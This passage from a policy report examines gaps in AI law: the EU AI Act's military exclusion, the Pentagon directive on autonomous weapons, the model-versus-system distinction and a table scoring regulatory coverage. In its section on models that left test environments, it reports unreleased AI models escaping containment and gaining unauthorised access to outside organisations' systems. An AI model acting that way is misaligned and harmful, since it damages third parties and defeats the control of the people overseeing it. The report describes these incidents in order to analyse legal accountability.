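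It can also be hard to tell whether an exclusion applies to a use. Verfassungsblog, a forum for legal scholars, points out that national security, which the AI Act excludes, is difficult to separate from public security, which it covers. Suppose an intelligence service and a police force use the same software to look for people planning violence at a demonstration. The service could call this national security, while the police would be enforcing the law, so the Act might apply only to the police's use.

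### When a military system moves to civilian use

The Act's exclusion for military, defence or national security purposes depends on how people sell and use a system, although the European Commission summarises it as covering systems "exclusively designed" for those purposes. Suppose a European army has software that finds people and vehicles in drone footage, and other organisations then start to use it.

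| What happens | Does the AI Act apply? | Who should ensure compliance |
|---|---|---|
| The army uses the software to watch a front line | No | Nobody |
| After a flood, rescuers borrow it for a week to find survivors | Yes, to the rescuers' use | The rescue service |
| Police borrow it to look for a suspect | Yes, to the police's use | The police force |
| The maker starts selling it to both armies and police forces | Yes, except to the armies' own use | The maker |

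The Act begins to apply to a military system with its first civilian use, even a temporary one, without a new sale. Conversely, a system sold for civilian purposes leaves the Act's scope when an army uses it for military purposes.

Being covered by the Act may create few duties at first. The rescuers might have almost none, because the Act imposes requirements only on certain categories of use. The police are more likely to have a high-risk system, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postpones the requirements for those systems to December 2027, for law enforcement too. A police force that borrowed the software in December 2026 would have to obey the Act's bans, which include most live face recognition by police in public places, but would not yet have to meet the requirements on risk management, record-keeping and human oversight.

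The recitals also give the user a responsibility it may be unable to fulfil. To check the software, the police would need to know what footage the maker trained it on, and the army may have classified that information. The maker had no duty to prepare civilian documents when it sold the software to the army. An army that expects to lend a system could ask for those documents in the original contract.

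### Tools that only advise

Besides software without a weapon, Directive 3000.09 excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms and mines, according to the Congressional Research Service. An AI agent, a program that uses a model to plan and carry out a series of steps, could therefore shut down an enemy's power grid in a cyberattack without coming under the directive, even if hospitals lost electricity.

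The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon requires an operator to have "selected" the target, so how it applies to software that proposes targets depends largely on what "selected" means. Suppose a model picks 30 buildings out of 10,000 images and an officer approves 28 of them after a quick look. The officer has formally selected the targets, so a guided missile that hits them counts as semi-autonomous, even though the model did most of the choosing. The directive would require tests of the missile but perhaps not of the model.

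Tan writes that it is unclear where AI that plans operations and proposes courses of action would fall under the Pentagon's definitions. In the war in Iran, AI has already been used to advise on steps before and after someone aims a weapon. As connected systems take over more of these steps, a policy written around individual weapons could leave out more of the decisions that determine who gets hit.

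If the definition of "weapon system" were broadened to include every program that contributes to a strike, four senior officials might have to review weather-forecasting and fuel-planning software. The department could instead extend the review only to software that identifies or ranks specific targets. That rule would include Maven and exclude weather forecasting, though contractors would probably argue about whether it covers programs that only highlight "areas of interest".

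### Models and systems

Companies that build models face another boundary, because the AI Act gives separate duties to providers of general-purpose models and providers of AI systems. The European Commission says a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system.

The EU AI Act's distinction between AI systems and models may narrow its military exclusion. The exclusion mentions only systems, while the Act's exemptions for research mention both. A company that sells a general-purpose model in the EU could therefore still owe the duties on models even if armies are among its customers. Testing the model for civilian buyers might then also protect people affected by its military use. But the article that contains the exclusion also says the Act must not affect member states' powers over national security, so a court might read the exclusion more broadly.

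For *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 80 policy documents and screened 896 academic papers. They found 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms but only 43 of AI models. They propose defining a model as its trained parameters and architecture, and a system as the model plus other components, including an interface.

Under that definition, a refusal that OpenAI trains into its model is part of the model, while a classifier that screens prompts is part of the system. A regulator that tested only the model would not learn whether the classifier worked. An integrator could also remove the classifier without changing the model, and the model would still pass the regulator's test.

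Courts and regulators have already had to decide which part of an AI system is at fault. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene material. The court blamed the developers and not the underlying model because components they had added led the model to produce the material.

Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT shows how a remedy can fail to address the complaint that prompted it. The data protection authority objected to how OpenAI had collected personal data to train the model. It let the service return after OpenAI added disclosures for users, which changed the system but did not remove any data from the model.

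### Rules that apply at the wrong time

Some rules cover a use but apply only at a particular moment. Purchasing rules, for example, may give an agency no right to test a chatbot that a vendor adds two years into a contract.

Rules that apply when a product is released can exempt products already on sale. According to the European Commission, a high-risk system that is already on the market when the AI Act's duties begin will generally come under them only if someone significantly modifies it, although systems that public authorities use have a separate deadline. If one company starts selling a tool for screening job applicants just before the start date and a competitor starts selling an almost identical one just after it, the competitor must comply at once, while the first company might not have to for years.

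Rules that apply at release also don't cover what happens before it. A developer may train a model for months and let its own staff use it for several more before selling it. During that time the model may be more capable than anything on sale, and fewer people outside the company know what it can do. Directive 3000.09 handles timing better for weapons because it requires approval before development and again before use.

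### Six regimes and eight technical layers

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) contains a larger table of this kind. The rows are eight layers of an AI system, from its training data to the actions it takes. The columns are the EU's AI Act, India's data protection law, American federal and state law, China's rules, and two voluntary standards: NIST's risk-management framework and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI.

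The scores run from 0 to 3:

- 0 if no provision reaches the layer
- 1 if a provision reaches it only indirectly or through voluntary guidance
- 2 if a duty of general scope reaches it
- 3 if a specific, enforceable duty targets it.

| Layer | EU | India | US | China | NIST | ISO | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source data | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2.3 |
| Information the system looks up | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.2 |
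| Model | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.3 |
| Output | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1.7 |
| Memory | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Agent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Action | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Feedback and monitoring | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.7 |

The row for agents has only two points, both from the voluntary standards. NIST's guidance mentions agents, and the ISO standard lists a system's autonomy as a factor to consider in assessing risk. Darapaneni and colleagues found no law that sets out how one agent may pass its authority to another, or what an agent must record when it does.

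The paper's running example is MedScan AI, a program that reads chest X-rays. In one Indian clinic, it can also order a follow-up test without human approval. Suppose it orders a test for a patient whose notes record that she declines further testing. According to the paper, the developer could have obeyed every rule that applied to the product, and none of those rules would have prevented the mistake or required the program to record why it happened.

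The scores are the researchers' own judgments. The European Commission, by contrast, considers the AI Act's definitions of models and systems broad enough to cover agents, although it calls its thinking preliminary. Providers of the most powerful models must also consider autonomous capabilities when they assess risks. If that justified raising the EU's score for agents from 0 to 2, the row's average would double to about 0.7, still the lowest in the table.

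The two readings partly address different questions. The Commission asks whether an agent is a product that the Act regulates, while Darapaneni and colleagues ask whether any rule controls how it receives and uses authority. An agent could be a regulated product and still give a second agent its permission to send payments, with no rule governing the handover.

Averages can also make the scores look more precise than they are. A 3 is not three times as much protection as a 1, and one well-enforced law may protect people more than six weak ones. The researchers note that financial law reaches further because it already regulates the decision to lend, but they applied the regimes only to a single medical product and included no defence rules. A column for Directive 3000.09 would probably score high on action for weapons but 0 for most uses of a language model.

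### Models that left their test environments

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had left a test environment and attacked systems at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption covers such testing.

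The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before somebody places a system or model on the market or puts it into service. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions". The companies could argue that they had planned only closed tests. Their critics could answer that the models still acted on real systems. MLex (2026) quotes Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, as saying the Act cannot create a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent leaves a controlled environment.

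It is also unclear whether the tests took place before the models were in service. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) argues that a company can put a system into service by using it internally. If OpenAI's engineers were already using a model to write code for the business, for example, testing it would no longer count as activity before deployment. The Commission told MLex that internal use might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would assess each case separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, said this did not provide enough legal certainty.

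The location of that internal use also matters, because the Act's definition of putting a system into service covers a developer's own use "in the Union" and both companies are American. Apollo Research suggests that the Act might still apply if European staff used the system or its output. If a model was already on sale in the EU when the company tested it, the exemption for testing before release would not apply.

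A separate exemption covers systems and models developed and put into service only for scientific research. Apollo Research considers it narrow, since a model that a company also uses to improve its products would not qualify. But the Act's recitals also exempt product-oriented testing before release, so a commercial purpose alone would not bring such a test under the Act.

The Commission has not decided any of this. By early September it had sent requests for information to more than 30 AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic had provided documents voluntarily, but the EU's AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to Constantin, who cites Euronews.

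Stanciuc (2026) reported on 6 December, in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, that the Commission was still assessing the replies. Formal proceedings could open in December or January and could lead to fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales. People familiar with the matter said the incidents might count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the Commission or a court accepts the exemption instead, legislators would have to change the Act to cover similar tests.

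### What general law already covers

Many apparent gaps exist only in rules about AI, and general law still applies. Companies that use the testing exemption must still follow other EU law, and a company that carelessly damages another's computers may have to pay compensation whether or not AI was involved. On the classified network, the law of war covers both proposing targets and directing a weapon. The Constitution and privacy statutes limit what analysts may do with information about Americans. If the coverage table had a column for general law, every row would have at least one entry.

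General law is also less vulnerable than AI-specific rules to narrow definitions and new policies. American lenders must give specific reasons when they refuse credit, whether a person or a model made the decision. According to Darapaneni and colleagues, the federal consumer finance agency issued guidance in 2022 and 2023 confirming that this requirement applied to complex models, and withdrew it in May 2025. The statute did not change, so a bank must still give specific reasons for refusing a loan, even if it used a model that nobody can explain.

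Criminal law fits the testing incidents less well. Hacking laws usually require that a person meant to gain access without permission. OpenAI's models left their test environment without human direction, according to MLex, so a prosecutor might find an intrusion but no person who intended it. A negligence claim would be easier to make, but a court would have little precedent for deciding what precautions a careful laboratory takes.

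The law of war requires commanders to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. Arguably, this includes finding out how often their software is wrong, in which case the law already requires some testing of programs that propose targets. But it does not specify a test, an acceptable error rate or an official who must sign off, so two commanders could interpret the same duty very differently.

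General law also usually depends on someone noticing the harm. Hugging Face could discover that someone had entered its systems. But an American would probably never learn that an analyst had used a classified network to search purchased records of her location, so she wouldn't know she had anything to sue over.
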